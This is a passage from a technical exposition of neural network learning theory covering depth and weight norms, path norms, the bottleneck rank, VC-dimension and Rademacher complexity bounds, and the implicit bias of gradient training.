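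The bottleneck rank of this function is 2. Suppose a single number were enough to determine the output. The region outside the pyramids is connected and the output is zero there, so the number's values on that region form an interval where the output is zero. A nonzero output requires a value beyond one of the interval's two ends. With three pyramids, two must share an end, and the same values just beyond it would have to give outputs in two different directions, which is impossible. By the bounds, the limiting cost is therefore between 1 and 2, and it would be 2 if the conjecture holds.

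The conjecture has not been proved in general, and Ongie and Parhi still give the two bounds in 2026. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves that the cost of residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, is also at most the bottleneck rank in the limit, after a suitable rescaling.

Even if the conjecture is true, rank alone barely distinguishes between functions with one output. Every such function has bottleneck rank 1 unless it is constant, so the limit is the same for a straight line and a sawtooth. The problem remains with several outputs. As Jacot notes in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features* (2023), a function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any data set by sending the data points to different places on a line and then sending those places to the required outputs. He also adds a correction for finite depth,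 which measures how regular the function is. The total sum of squares is then roughly L times the rank, plus this correction, so the depth L determines their relative weight.

### One input: depth saves at most half

Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) reached a very different conclusion in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* using the path norm. They proved that extra depth hardly reduces this norm for functions of one input. If a ReLU network of any depth and width has path norm P and computes a function on an interval, a depth-2 network can compute the same function with a path norm of at most 2P.

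Their norm includes the biases, so their proof uses heights as well as slopes. If the norm excludes the biases, a shorter version of the argument uses only slopes. Let J(f) be the total change in slope of the function f when it is extended horizontally beyond both ends of the interval.

1. For a linear function wx + b, the slope goes from 0 to w at one end and back to 0 at the other. So J is 2|w|.

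2. For a weighted sum of functions, J is at most the sum of their J values, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Adding a constant changes nothing.

3. Applying a ReLU never increases J. The ReLU replaces f by zero on every stretch where f is negative. If f enters such a stretch with slope −a and leaves it with slope b, its slope changes by at least a + b in between. After the replacement, the slope goes from −a to 0 and later from 0 to b, which is a change of exactly a + b. The same holds at the ends of the interval, where a or b is 0.

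4. Going through the network layer by layer, J of the output is therefore at most 2P.

5. By the formula of Savarese and colleagues, a depth-2 network can compute the output with a path norm no larger than the total change in slope inside the interval or the size of the sum of the outer slopes, whichever is larger. Neither exceeds J, so a path norm of 2P is enough.

The factor of two cannot be improved. On the interval from −1 to 1, the function 0.01[x + 1/2]+ − 0.99[x − 1/2]+ has a path norm of 1. It rises slightly, turns down and soon becomes negative. Passing it through one more ReLU leaves the path norm at 1 but adds a kink where the function reaches zero, which brings the total change in slope to 1.98. A depth-2 network therefore needs a path norm of at least 1.98 to represent the new function, although a depth-3 network can represent it with a path norm of 1. Nakhleh and Nowak conjecture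 that, for functions of one input, adding layers beyond depth 3 does not reduce the path norm further.

The result also extends to GELU and several other activation functions related to the ReLU, but the constant that replaces 2 may grow with depth, in some cases exponentially.

### High frequencies with many inputs

The one-input theorem also restricts networks with many inputs. Along any straight line, such a network is a one-input network whose path norm is no larger than the original's. The total change in slope along any line through the centre of the unit ball is therefore at most twice the original network's path norm, at any depth.

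A wave of height 1 that completes n cycles along a diameter of the ball has a total change in slope of 4πn², so its path norm is at least 2πn². This bound is about 628 for 10 cycles and 62,800 for 100, and extra layers do not lower it.

Nakhleh and Nowak conclude that separations based on rapidly oscillating targets, including the result of Parkinson and colleagues, depend on measures that do not fully count amplification across layers. This explanation does not account for the result of Parkinson and colleagues. Their depth-3 network has polynomially many paths from input to output, and the product of the weights along each path is polynomial, so its path norm is polynomial too. At depth 2, the path norm is at least a constant times R₂, which is exponential. The gap between depths 2 and 3 is therefore also exponential when measured by the path norm.

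The two results are compatible because the target's frequency grows only polynomially with d. The frequency bound forces the path norm to be polynomially large at every depth. The exponentially large norm at depth 2 arises instead because a function of x·x′ is hard to build from units that each vary in one direction. The pyramid also benefits from the extra depth, since its path norm is 4 at depth 3 and infinite at depth 2, as Nakhleh and Nowak point out.

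### The sawtooth under both measures

The disagreement concerns functions that gain from many layers, such as Telgarsky's sawtooth. With k = 10 compositions, the sawtooth has 1,024 straight pieces between 0 and 1, whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. The slope changes by 2,048 at each of the 1,023 kinks, so the norm at depth 2 is 1,023 × 2,048 = 2,095,104.

For the deep network, it helps to write the tent as

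g(x) = 1 − [2x − 1]+ − [1 − 2x]+.

Composing it ten times gives ten hidden layers of two units each. The two weights in the first layer have size 2, as do the four weights between each pair of neighbouring hidden layers, and the two output weights have size 1. The sum of squares is 8 + 9 × 16 + 2 = 154, and rescaling the layers against each other lowers it to about 137. For general k the result is

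(k + 1)·16^(k/(k+1)),

which grows in proportion to k. The path norm grows exponentially, because every tent multiplies it by 4. After ten tents it is 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576.

No network of this depth can do better on either measure. Continued horizontally beyond 0 and 1, the sawtooth has a total change in slope of 2 × 4¹⁰, so the argument above gives a path norm of at least 4¹⁰ at any depth. Nakhleh and Nowak state almost the same bound, 1,047,552. They also prove that a network of depth L whose squared weights sum to S has a path norm of at most

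(S/L)^(L/2).

For L = 11 and a path norm of 4¹⁰, S must be at least 137.

| | Depth 2 | Depth 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 1,024 | 20 |
| Smallest sum of squares | 4,190,208 | about 137 |
| Representation cost (the sum divided by the depth) | 2,095,104 | about 12.4 |
| Smallest path norm | 2,095,104 | 1,048,576 |

More layers reduce the sum of squares further. If a single unit carries the value of each tent to the next, the depth is 20 and the sum falls to 80, but the path norm stays at 4¹⁰.

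### Should scaling across layers count?

Amplification that builds up from layer to layer increases the path norm much more than the sum of squared weights. Doubling every weight in the depth-11 network, and adjusting the biases to match, multiplies both the output and the path norm by 2¹¹ = 2,048, but multiplies the sum of squares by only 4.

The sawtooth needs this amplification. Each layer stretches the interval to twice its length and folds it in half, and without the stretching there is nothing to fold. Nakhleh and Nowak illustrate this by shrinking the tent to a sixth of its height before composing it with itself. Composing ten copies of the shrunken tent gives a single tent of height 1/118,098.

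A straight line is a useful comparison because depth cannot make it any simpler. On the interval from 0 to 1, the smallest sum of squares for a line with slope 1,048,576 is 2,097,152 at depth 2 and about 137 at depth 11. The sawtooth's sum falls from 4,190,208 to the same 137. So, apart from a factor of two, depth reduces the sum of squares for the sawtooth no more than it does for plain multiplication by a large number.

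Ongie and Parhi's quasi-norm removes this effect. It raises the depth-11 cost, about 12.4, to the power 11/2, which gives 1,048,576, exactly the path norm.

The main argument for using the sum of squares as it stands is that weight decay penalises it in training. As Parkinson and colleagues show, minimising the sample loss plus a multiple of the squared weights amounts to minimising the loss plus a multiple of R_L(f). This holds whether or not R_L is a norm. The small increase in penalty for amplification therefore helps explain which functions weight decay favours. At depth 11, making a line 1,000 times steeper multiplies its penalty by only about 3.5.

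Nakhleh and Nowak argue for the path norm because it is a true norm on functions. Doubling a function doubles its path norm at every depth, so values at different depths are comparable. Any remaining reduction from extra depth must come from applying the ReLU repeatedly, since spreading amplification over more layers no longer lowers the norm. They find that it does lower three other published measures that add up a contribution from every layer.

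I think the path norm is the better measure for studying what depth contributes to a function, while R_L is the right one for studying what weight decay does.

At a fixed depth, R_L and its power rank all functions in the same order, so the same function minimizes both among those that fit the data exactly. The choice between them matters when either is traded off against training error, because R_L grows much more slowly than its power as a function becomes steeper.

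The path norm can also rank functions differently from either of them. Placing two networks side by side adds their path norms, but the quasi-norm of the combined function can be up to 2^(L/2 − 1) times the sum of the two quasi-norms. The two-output example above reaches this factor. Weight decay therefore biases deep networks toward doing few things in parallel, consistent with the bottleneck rank, while the path norm has no such bias.

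### Beyond depth 3

Little is known about what a fourth layer of weights adds under either measure. Nobody knows whether any function has a finite norm at depth 4 and an infinite one at depth 3. With up to 11 inputs, every piecewise linear function with finitely many pieces has a finite norm at depth 3, so none of these can be an example. Nakhleh and Nowak proved that if adding one layer does not enlarge the set of functions with path norm at most 1, adding more layers does not enlarge it either.

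Safran's width separation for every pair of neighbouring depths does not show whether extra depth reduces the norm. Turning it into a result about norms would require a version of the sampling argument for deeper networks and a deep network of moderate norm for his targets. But the deep network he constructs has to magnify tiny cubes by an exponentially large factor.

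## How does each measure bound the number of examples needed?

For a ReLU classifier, training error reliably predicts the error on new inputs once the number of examples is well above the number of weights times the depth. For networks with one hidden layer and weight norm R, a number of examples proportional to R² is enough, even with infinitely many units. When a network has more weights than training examples, only the norm-based bound can be informative. Both bounds give a sufficient number of examples, so a large value does not show that learning will fail. To prove that depth reduces the number of examples needed, Parkinson and colleagues had to show separately that depth-2 learning fails.

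### Counting labellings

Suppose a network classifies inputs by the sign of its output. It shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them positive or negative, some choice of weights produces that labelling. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set the network can shatter. For example, the output of a network with one input and one hidden layer of k ReLUs crosses zero at most k + 1 times. The network cannot give k + 3 points alternating labels, which would take k + 2 crossings, so its VC dimension is at most k + 2.

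If there are many more examples than the VC dimension D, most labellings are out of the network's reach, so a good fit is unlikely to be a coincidence. In the standard bound, which Bartlett quotes in his 1996 paper, the error on new inputs exceeds the error on m training examples by at most

√((c/m)(D·log(m/D) + log(1/δ))),

with probability 1 − δ, where c is a constant. This holds for any distribution of the inputs and any training method.

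Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* that the VC dimension of ReLU networks with W weights and L layers is at most of order W·L·log W. The proof counts how many labellings of m fixed inputs the network can produce as its weights vary.

1. Whether a unit in the first layer is on at a given input depends on the sign of a linear function of its weights. With k units there are mk such functions. Their signs can combine in at most about (mk)^(W₁) ways, where W₁ is the number of weights in the first layer.

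2. Fix one of these combinations. The inputs to the next layer's ReLUs are then polynomials in the weights of the first two layers, and a similar count applies. Layer i multiplies the number of combinations by at most (4emL)^(Wᵢ), where Wᵢ counts all the weights up to that layer.

3. The exponents add up to at most WL. Shattering m points takes 2^m labellings, which is possible only if m is at most of order W·L·log W.

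A weight near the input appears in more of the exponents, so it can contribute more to the VC dimension than one near the output.

The bound is close to the best possible. Bartlett and colleagues built ReLU networks with a VC dimension of order W·L·log(W/L) by storing labels in the binary digits of the weights. Each block of five layers reads about ½log₂(W/L) digits, so a deeper network can use more digits per weight. For units that output only 0 or 1, the largest VC dimension is of order W·log W, whatever the depth.

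### Ten times more weights than examples

A network with 100 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 ReLUs has 102,001 weights and biases. It can produce every labelling of 10,000 training examples if no 101 of them lie on one hyperplane. The positive examples can be split into groups of at most 100, each with a hyperplane that passes through its points and no other examples. Three units make a thin ridge of height 1 along each hyperplane. The sum of the ridges is 1 at every positive example and 0 at every negative one, and subtracting 1/2 gives the right signs. This takes at most 300 of the 1,000 units.

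Using all its units, the network can shatter 33,300 points in this way, so its VC dimension is at least that large. The explicit form of the upper bound by Bartlett and colleagues puts it at no more than about 3.5 million. With 10,000 examples, even the lower figure makes the error bound vacuous. A sharper analysis of the network's size could not help, because any guarantee that depends only on size must also hold when the labels are random. In that case, the network can fit all the examples but will still be wrong on half of the new ones.

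Counting weights works better if one chooses the network's size to suit the number of examples, as in the regression theorem of Li and colleagues in the third section. Bartlett started from the opposite situation in 1996, because networks often performed well when trained on far fewer examples than they had weights.

### Matching random signs

Bounds based on the norm use a different measure of how flexible a class of functions is. Fix m inputs x₁, …, x_m and give each a random sign εᵢ, which is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The Rademacher complexity of the class is the average, over all choices of signs, of the largest value that any function h in the class gives to

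(1/m) Σ εᵢh(xᵢ).

A single function has Rademacher complexity zero, because the random signs cancel on average. A class that can output every pattern of 1 and −1 on the m inputs has complexity at least 1. A standard theorem uses this complexity to bound the gap between a function's average loss on new examples and its average loss on the training set. If the slope of the loss is at most 1, the largest such gap in the class is, in expectation, at most twice the Rademacher complexity.

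For one hidden layer of ReLUs, the complexity is at most 2R/√m. Here R limits the sum of |aⱼ||wⱼ| over the units, and the inputs have length at most 1. (A bias counts as a weight on an extra input fixed at 1.)

1. After rescaling, the network is R times a weighted average of units with |w| = 1, some with a minus sign. An average cannot match the random signs better than the best unit in it. The sum for the network is therefore at most R times the largest size of (1/m) Σ εᵢ[w·xᵢ]+ for a single unit. The number of units no longer matters.

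2. We need the size of this sum, whichever its sign. Since the random signs are symmetric, replacing its size by its value costs at most a factor of two.

3. Remove the ReLUs one example at a time. Averaging over the sign of x₁ means choosing two vectors w and w′, one for each sign, and the terms with x₁ contribute half of [w·x₁]+ − [w′·x₁]+. A ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers, so this difference is at most |w·x₁ − w′·x₁|. We can swap w and w′ without changing the other terms, so the largest value does not fall if we replace the ReLU by its argument.

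4. What remains is the largest value of w·(Σ εᵢxᵢ)/m, which is the length of Σ εᵢxᵢ divided by m. The random signs cancel the cross terms, so the expected squared length is Σ|xᵢ|², or at most m. The expected length is then at most √m.

If the network with 102,001 weights has norm 2, the expected gap on 10,000 examples is at most 4 × 2/√10,000 = 0.08. The bound would be the same for a network with a million units and the same norm. A norm of 25 or more raises the bound to at least 1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The theorem also implies that some labelling of the 10,000 examples by 1 and −1 requires a norm of at least 50. The norm can therefore give different bounds for networks that have the same VC dimension bound.

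The two measures again rank the tent of width 0.002 and the function x² in opposite orders. Three units compute the tent, and networks with three units and one input have a VC dimension of at most 5. The tent's norm is 4,000, so with m examples the norm bound is of order 4,000/√m, which stays above 1 until there are about 16 million examples. Approximating x² with ever smaller error requires networks whose VC dimension grows without limit, but a norm of 2 is enough for all of them, so the norm bound is of order 2/√m.

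### Bartlett's theorem

Bartlett proved the first result of this kind for networks of any fixed depth. His networks have sigmoid units and n inputs of bounded size, and the absolute weights into each unit sum to at most A. The number of units is unlimited. He calls an example distinctly correct if the network's output has the right sign and exceeds a chosen threshold in size. The probability of misclassifying a new input is then at most the fraction of training examples that are not distinctly correct, plus a term of order

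(cA)^(L(L + 1)/2) · √((log n)/m),

ignoring other logarithms and treating the threshold as fixed.

Because of the threshold, the bound does not depend on the number of units. Networks with small weights can shatter arbitrarily many points by producing tiny outputs of the right sign, so their VC dimension can be infinite. If every output must clear the threshold, they can shatter only a limited number. To find that number, Bartlett used Maurey's sampling argument to replace a network of any width with a small one, because there are far fewer essentially different small networks to count.

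The exponent grows with the square of the depth, from 3 at depth 2 to 15 at depth 5 and 55 at depth 10. If cA is 2, the factor at depth 10 is about 3.6 × 10¹⁶, and the number of examples grows as the square of this factor.

### From an exponential factor to a square root

*Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* (Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, 2015) gives a much smaller factor for ReLU networks, though the factor is still exponential in depth. One version of the theorem uses the Frobenius norm of each layer, which is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Let M be the product of these norms over all layers. For inputs of length at most 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most of order 2^(L − 1)·M/√m.

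The proof removes one layer at a time. For fixed hidden layers, the best output weights point along the vector of sums Σ εᵢzⱼ(xᵢ), where zⱼ is the output of hidden unit j. This gives the norm of the output layer times the length of the vector. For a given Frobenius norm in the layer below, the vector is longest when all the weight goes to the one unit that best matches the random signs, so adding more units makes no difference. Removing the ReLU from this unit introduces a factor of two, as it did for one hidden layer, and leaves a network with one layer fewer. After L − 1 steps, the factors multiply to 2^(L − 1).

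Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, kept the factor of two at each step but moved it inside a logarithm. For any positive number λ, the average of a random quantity X is at most (1/λ) times the logarithm of the average of e^(λX). Removing the layers inside the exponential gives

(1/λ)·log(2^L · average of e^(λZ)),  with Z = M|Σ εᵢxᵢ|.

The factor 2^L now adds only L·ln 2/λ. The average of Z is at most M√m, and its fluctuations add at most λM²m/2. Choosing the best λ and dividing by m bounds the Rademacher complexity by

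(1 + √(2L·ln 2)) · M/√m.

| Depth | Factor 2^(L − 1) | Factor 1 + √(2L·ln 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 4 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 512 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 563 trillion | 9.3 |

The same method works for Bartlett's limit on each unit. If the absolute weights into every unit sum to at most A, Golowich and colleagues bound the complexity by 2A^L·√(L + 1 + log n)/√m for n inputs between −1 and 1. At depth 10, the exponent of A falls from 55 to 10. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* compares a bound of this form with one based on size. The size-based bound is of order width times depth divided by √m, so it grows without limit as the network widens.

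### The exponential growth that remains

The product M can itself grow exponentially with depth. If each of the L layers has a Frobenius norm of 2, M is 2^L. Even a layer that passes ten numbers on unchanged has a Frobenius norm of √10, so ten such layers multiply M by 100,000. Golowich and colleagues acknowledge that assuming a bounded product is quite restrictive in practice.

M also settles part of the previous section's dispute about amplification across layers. After the best rescaling, M equals Ongie and Parhi's quasi-norm, which is above one million for the 10-fold sawtooth at both depth 2 and depth 11. The number of examples in the bound is of order M², which is above one trillion at both depths. Under this bound, the small sum of squares at depth 11 therefore does not make the sawtooth easy to learn. Neyshabur and colleagues proved that if one limits only the total sum of squares,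 the number of examples needed for the whole class must grow exponentially with depth, regardless of how the bound is derived.

The remaining factor √L is less firmly established. A chain with one ReLU per layer computes the same functions as a single ReLU, so its complexity is of order M/√m at any depth. Golowich and colleagues found a bound without L for general ReLU networks too. Let Γ be a lower limit on the product of the layers' spectral norms, where the spectral norm is the largest factor by which a layer's weights stretch any vector. If M/Γ is moderate and the network is deep, one of the early layers must be close to rank 1, so it passes on little more than a single number. The rest of the network is then a function of one variable with a limited slope, and its depth hardly matters. Up to logarithms of m, the result is of order

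M · √(log(M/Γ)) / m^(1/4).

Because this bound shrinks with the fourth root of m, halving it takes 16 times as many examples, compared with four times as many for the √L bound. Ignoring constants and logarithms of m, this bound is smaller than the √L bound only if L exceeds √m·log(M/Γ), which is 100·log(M/Γ) layers for 10,000 examples. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the √L bound by replacing L with a sum that has one term per layer. If the terms shrink quickly enough, the sum stays bounded however many layers there are.

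For networks with one input, the path norm's bound on the number of examples needed does not depend on depth. Extra depth reduces this norm by at most half, so, as *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* points out, the complexity bounds for the shallow class also hold for the deep class.

### Which norms make width irrelevant?

Only some limits on the weights remove the width from the bound. Neyshabur and colleagues analysed a family of limits with two exponents, p for combining the weights into each unit and q for combining the units. With p = q = 2, for example, the limit applies to the sum of the squared weights. They showed that the width disappears from the bound if 1/p + 1/q is at least 1. Otherwise, wide enough networks of depth 3 or more can shatter any number of points, however small the limit.

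An example is a limit on the Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights (p = 2, q = ∞). If we replace a hidden unit with H identical copies and a unit in the next layer averages them, the averaging weights are 1/H each and their Euclidean length is 1/√H. These weights can then be multiplied by √H without exceeding a limit of 1. More copies therefore allow more amplification, and so a larger class of functions.

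Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2022), in *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks*, settled the case of the spectral norm for networks with a single output. Suppose the hidden layer has spectral norm at most B and the output weights have length at most b. If the input dimension is large enough, a ReLU network of width k can shatter on the order of b²B²k/ε² points with margin ε, so the number of examples needed grows with the width. If B bounds the Frobenius norm instead, then for every activation that is zero at zero and has slope at most 1, about b²B²/ε² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors.

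One example is a k × k matrix whose entries are randomly 1/√k or −1/√k. Its spectral norm stays near 2 as k grows, because the positive and negative entries mostly cancel. Replacing every entry with its absolute value, as a pair of ReLUs can do, removes the cancellation and raises the spectral norm to √k, or 100 for k = 10,000. The Frobenius norm is √k before and after, so it already accounts for the larger spectral norm.

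| Limit on the weights | Bound without the width? |
|---|---|
| Largest single weight (parameter radius) | no |
| Euclidean length of each unit's incoming weights | no |
| Spectral norm of each layer | no for ReLUs in general |
| Sum of absolute weights into each unit | yes |
| Frobenius norm of each layer | yes |
| Path norm | yes |

In some cases, bounding the spectral norm is enough to bound the number of examples needed. Vardi and colleagues proved this for networks with one hidden layer and a very smooth activation, such as a polynomial or the error function, and for some convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights on different parts of the input. Their lower bound requires an activation with a kink at zero.

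### Distance from the starting point

Training normally starts from random weights, and the hidden weights often move only a short distance from them. A bound based on this distance could therefore be much smaller than one based on the weights themselves. Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, showed that this approach can fail if the activation can combine its inputs arbitrarily, even with a slope of at most 1. In their construction, the starting weights encode which example is the input, a change of Frobenius norm 1 encodes all the labels, and the activation selects the label for that example. Such networks can shatter any number of points, even though the starting weights are tiny.

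The results are better for activations that act on each unit separately. For networks with one hidden layer, Magen and Shamir obtained a bound that depends on neither the width nor the number of inputs. The bound requires a smooth activation, so it does not cover ReLUs.

Learning can succeed even when a bound fails. For some problems with a linear predictor and a convex loss, the training loss can be far from the true loss for some predictor in the class, however many examples there are. Yet stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after one example at a time, still learns from on the order of B²/ε² examples, where B is the allowed distance from the starting weights.

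In April 2026, Lei and Xie (2026), in *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks*, replaced the Frobenius distance by a path norm of the change in the hidden weights,

Σ |aⱼ||wⱼ − wⱼ⁰|,

where wⱼ⁰ is the starting value of wⱼ. Suppose that there are 10,000 units with output weights of 1/100 and starting input weights of length 1. The ordinary path norm, with Euclidean lengths for the input weights, is 100 at the start. If training then moves the hidden layer by a Frobenius distance of 2, the new quantity is at most 2. Their bound multiplies it by a factor that grows only as the square root of the logarithm of the width, and it holds for ReLUs and any other activation with a bounded slope. A second term depends on the hidden units' outputs at the starting weights, and it can still grow with the width if those outputs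 are not small. Lei and Xie report values below 1 for trained networks with many more weights than examples.

Bounds for deep networks are less settled. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) discusses bounds that exploit low-rank layers. One recent bound of this kind still has an explicit factor exponential in depth. Its authors conjecture that a more careful analysis could remove this factor.

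### Does depth reduce the number of examples?

The exponential gap in norm between depths 2 and 3 from the previous section suggests that depth-3 networks need far fewer examples than depth-2 networks to learn some functions. It does not prove this, because a large norm at depth 2 only makes the upper bound on the number of examples large. Parkinson and colleagues therefore studied what learners that prefer small norms return.

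The learner balances the training loss against the representation cost R_L, with no limit on width. The analysis covers all Pareto-optimal networks. A network is Pareto-optimal if no other network of the same depth improves one of these two quantities without worsening the other. Every network that minimises the training loss plus a positive multiple of R_L is Pareto-optimal, so these networks include the ideal result of training with weight decay.

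The comparison deliberately favours depth 2. The depth-2 learner may pick the Pareto-optimal network with the smallest error on new examples, which no real learner could identify. The depth-3 learner follows a concrete rule. To reach an error of ε, it takes the lowest-cost network among those with a training loss of at most ε/4, or any of them whose cost is within a constant factor of the lowest.

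The target is the sawtooth of √d·(x·x′) from the previous section, where x and x′ are uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions. Parkinson and colleagues proved two bounds for it:

- At depth 2, there is a constant C such that, for large d, fewer than 2^(Cd) examples leave an expected squared error of at least 0.0001.
- At depth 3, a number of examples of order d¹⁵·log(1/δ)/ε² gives a squared error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ.

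An error of 0.0001 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of 0.01, which is small for a function that varies between −1 and 1, so the first bound, taken literally, would allow the depth-2 learner to do quite well. Parkinson and colleagues note that larger values are possible, and a step in their proof supports about 0.003. The other bound is also loose because, ignoring constants, 2^d overtakes d¹⁵ only at about d = 100. The theorem therefore describes how the numbers of examples grow with d and gives little guidance for small d.

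### The network that memorises

The depth-2 bound depends on a network that fits every example, is zero almost everywhere else, and has a moderate norm whatever the labels are.

1. Draw m examples. In high dimensions, random points on a sphere are far apart. With probability at least 1/2, no two of the inputs are closer than a distance η of about m^(−2/(d − 1)). For d = 50 and a million examples, η is about 0.56.

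2. All the inputs (x, x′) have length √2. Through each one, take the hyperplane perpendicular to its direction, which touches the sphere of radius √2 at that point. Every other example is at least η²/(2√2) away from this hyperplane, or about 0.11 in the example.

3. Place a ridge along the hyperplane, using three units that form a tent in the perpendicular direction. Give it the height of the example's label, and make it narrow enough to be zero at all the other examples.

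4. Add up the ridges. The network has 3m units, and its cost is at most a constant times m^((d + 3)/(d − 1)). For large d this is nearly proportional to m. In the example, the cost is at most about 72 million.

This network has zero training loss, so no Pareto-optimal network can have a larger norm. But by the norm separation, every depth-2 network that is close to the target has a norm exponential in d. With too few examples, memorising them requires a smaller norm than approximating the target, so no Pareto-optimal network can approximate the target well, even with many more units.

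At depth 3, some networks close to the target have cost of order d^(5/2), so the learner's rule returns a network whose cost is no higher. Neyshabur and colleagues bound the Rademacher complexity of depth-3 networks with cost K by order K^(3/2)/√m. The squared loss contributes another factor of K^(3/2), because the outputs can be that large. The gap between the training loss and the true error is then of order K³/√m, or d^(15/2)/√m, and bringing it below ε/2 requires the d¹⁵/ε² examples stated in the theorem. The exponential factor in the Neyshabur bound is only 4 at depth 3, so it doesn't change the order.

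### Can depth 2 be better?

Parkinson and colleagues proved that, for the same input distribution, any target function with values between −1 and 1 that is easy to learn at depth 2 cannot be exponentially harder to learn at depth 3. The proof again relies mainly on the memorising network.

Suppose the depth-2 learner needs only m₂ examples for a small error. Its network costs no more than one that memorises those examples, so the target has an accurate depth-2 approximation with a cost of roughly m₂. Adding a layer that passes the inputs on unchanged turns this into a depth-3 network with a cost of order d + m₂. The depth-3 learner then finds a network of similar cost, and the Rademacher bound guarantees that it generalises. For large d, and ignoring the dependence on δ, order (d + m₂)⁶/ε² examples are enough, where m₂ is the number the depth-2 learner needs for an error of ε/64.

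The theorem rules out an exponential advantage for depth 2, but the sixth power still allows a large practical advantage. If m₂ is 1,000, the guarantee for depth 3 requires at least about 10¹⁸ examples. Parkinson and colleagues conjecture that far fewer would be enough.

Both theorems concern learning with a preference for small norms, and this preference causes the hardness at depth 2. There is a single target for each d, so a method that always guessed this target would need no examples. The input distribution was chosen for convenience, though the memorising construction should extend to other smooth distributions on spheres. The slope of the target grows with d, so the theorem does not cover targets that vary slowly.

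The learners are also idealized. Finding the smallest-norm network that fits the data may be hard, and gradient-based training is not guaranteed to reach a Pareto-optimal network at either depth. Parkinson and colleagues call the effect of training dynamics on depth separation a major open question.

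## Do trained networks behave as the norm theory says?

Trained networks behave only partly as the norm theory says. With weight decay, training can reach the smallest possible norm in simple cases, and training a classifier tends to enlarge its margin relative to its norm even without weight decay. In regression without weight decay, training can leave the norm large or drive it to infinity. The evidence that networks with low norms predict well is mixed. Across thousands of image classifiers, the path norm predicted the gap between training and test error moderately well, but several other norms tended to be larger when the gap was smaller, the opposite of what the theory suggests.

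### Training with a penalty on the weights

Weight decay adds a small multiple λ of the sum of the squared weights to the training loss, so every training step also shrinks the weights slightly. For wide enough networks, this is equivalent to penalising the representation cost. Savarese and colleagues trained two networks on ten data points with λ = 0.00001, and both reached the minimum cost. Half the sum of their squared weights also equalled this minimum, which is possible only if training had balanced each unit's input and output weights.

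The equivalence holds at the global minimum, which training may not find on harder problems. It also depends on the training method. Developers usually train large language models with AdamW, which divides each component of the loss gradient by its recent typical size but shrinks the weights directly, without that division. AdamW therefore does not, in general, settle at weights that minimise the loss plus a multiple of the sum of their squares.

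### Classifiers and their margins

The usual training losses for classifiers behave like a sum of terms e^(−q), one per example, where q is the network's output times the correct label (1 or −1). Once every q is positive, the network classifies all the training examples correctly, but multiplying its weights by a number above 1 still lowers the loss. No finite weights minimise the loss, so the norm grows without limit during training.

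The relative sizes of the weights can still settle. Take two depth-2 networks without biases that have the same sum of squared weights. Suppose the smallest q over the training examples, called the margin, is 1 for one network and 1.1 for the other. Multiplying all the weights by 10 multiplies the outputs by 100. The largest loss terms are then e^(−100) and e^(−110), the second about 22,000 times smaller. As the weights grow, a larger margin at the same norm reduces the loss by a larger factor.

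Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that linear classifiers approach the largest possible margin in this way, though very slowly. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep ReLU networks without biases. They divide the margin by the Lth power of the norm, where L is the depth and the norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so that rescaling all the weights together doesn't change the result. Once the training loss is low enough, a smoothed version of this normalised margin never decreases. Among networks with every q at least 1, the one with the smallest norm has the largest normalised margin, so training pushes towards a low representation cost.

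Training may not reach the largest margin. For ReLU networks, the proof assumes infinitely small steps and shows only that the weights approach a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin. Such a direction may not maximise the margin. The approach is also slow, because the norm grows as (log t)^(1/L), where t is training time and L is depth. At depth 2, increasing training from 10,000 steps to 100 million increases the norm by only about 41%. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on handwritten digits with a constant step size, the normalised margin was about 0.00018 after 10,000 passes through the data and still rising. Enlarging the steps as the loss fell raised it to about 0.0012, with a training loss below 10^(−800), far lower than ordinary training reaches.

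Chizat and Bach (2020) proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Wide Two-layer Neural Networks* that, for one hidden layer, the limit is the global optimum. Their norm is the sum of |aᵢ||wᵢ| with the biases included in the input weights. The theorem assumes that training converges and that there are infinitely many units whose starting weights cover all directions. It covers squared ReLUs, but for ordinary ReLUs it needs an assumption that Chizat and Bach consider too strong. They give no estimate of the training time.

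In one experiment, networks with 1,000 ReLUs classified points with 15 inputs, only two of which mattered. Training only the output layer maximises the margin for a kernel norm, and it gave a higher test error than training both layers. In another run, with two inputs and very large starting weights, the network first approached the solution of a kernel method and only later the one that the theorem predicts. The scale of the starting weights and the length of training can therefore determine which norm describes the result.

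### A regression problem where every norm diverges

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a small problem in which training without weight decay does the opposite of minimising a norm. A deep linear network has to learn a 2 × 2 matrix from three of its entries. The top-right and bottom-left entries are 1, the bottom-right entry is 0, and the top-left entry x is unknown. Every norm is near its minimum only when x is moderate, and several standard norms are smallest at x = 0. But a very large x brings the matrix close to rank 1.

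1. With infinitely small steps and suitably balanced starting weights, training never changes the sign of the matrix's determinant. For many common random starting weights, the determinant is positive with probability 1/2.

2. If it is positive, x times the bottom-right entry stays larger than the product of the other two entries.

3. As the network fits the data, that product approaches 1 and the bottom-right entry approaches 0. The size of x must therefore go to infinity.

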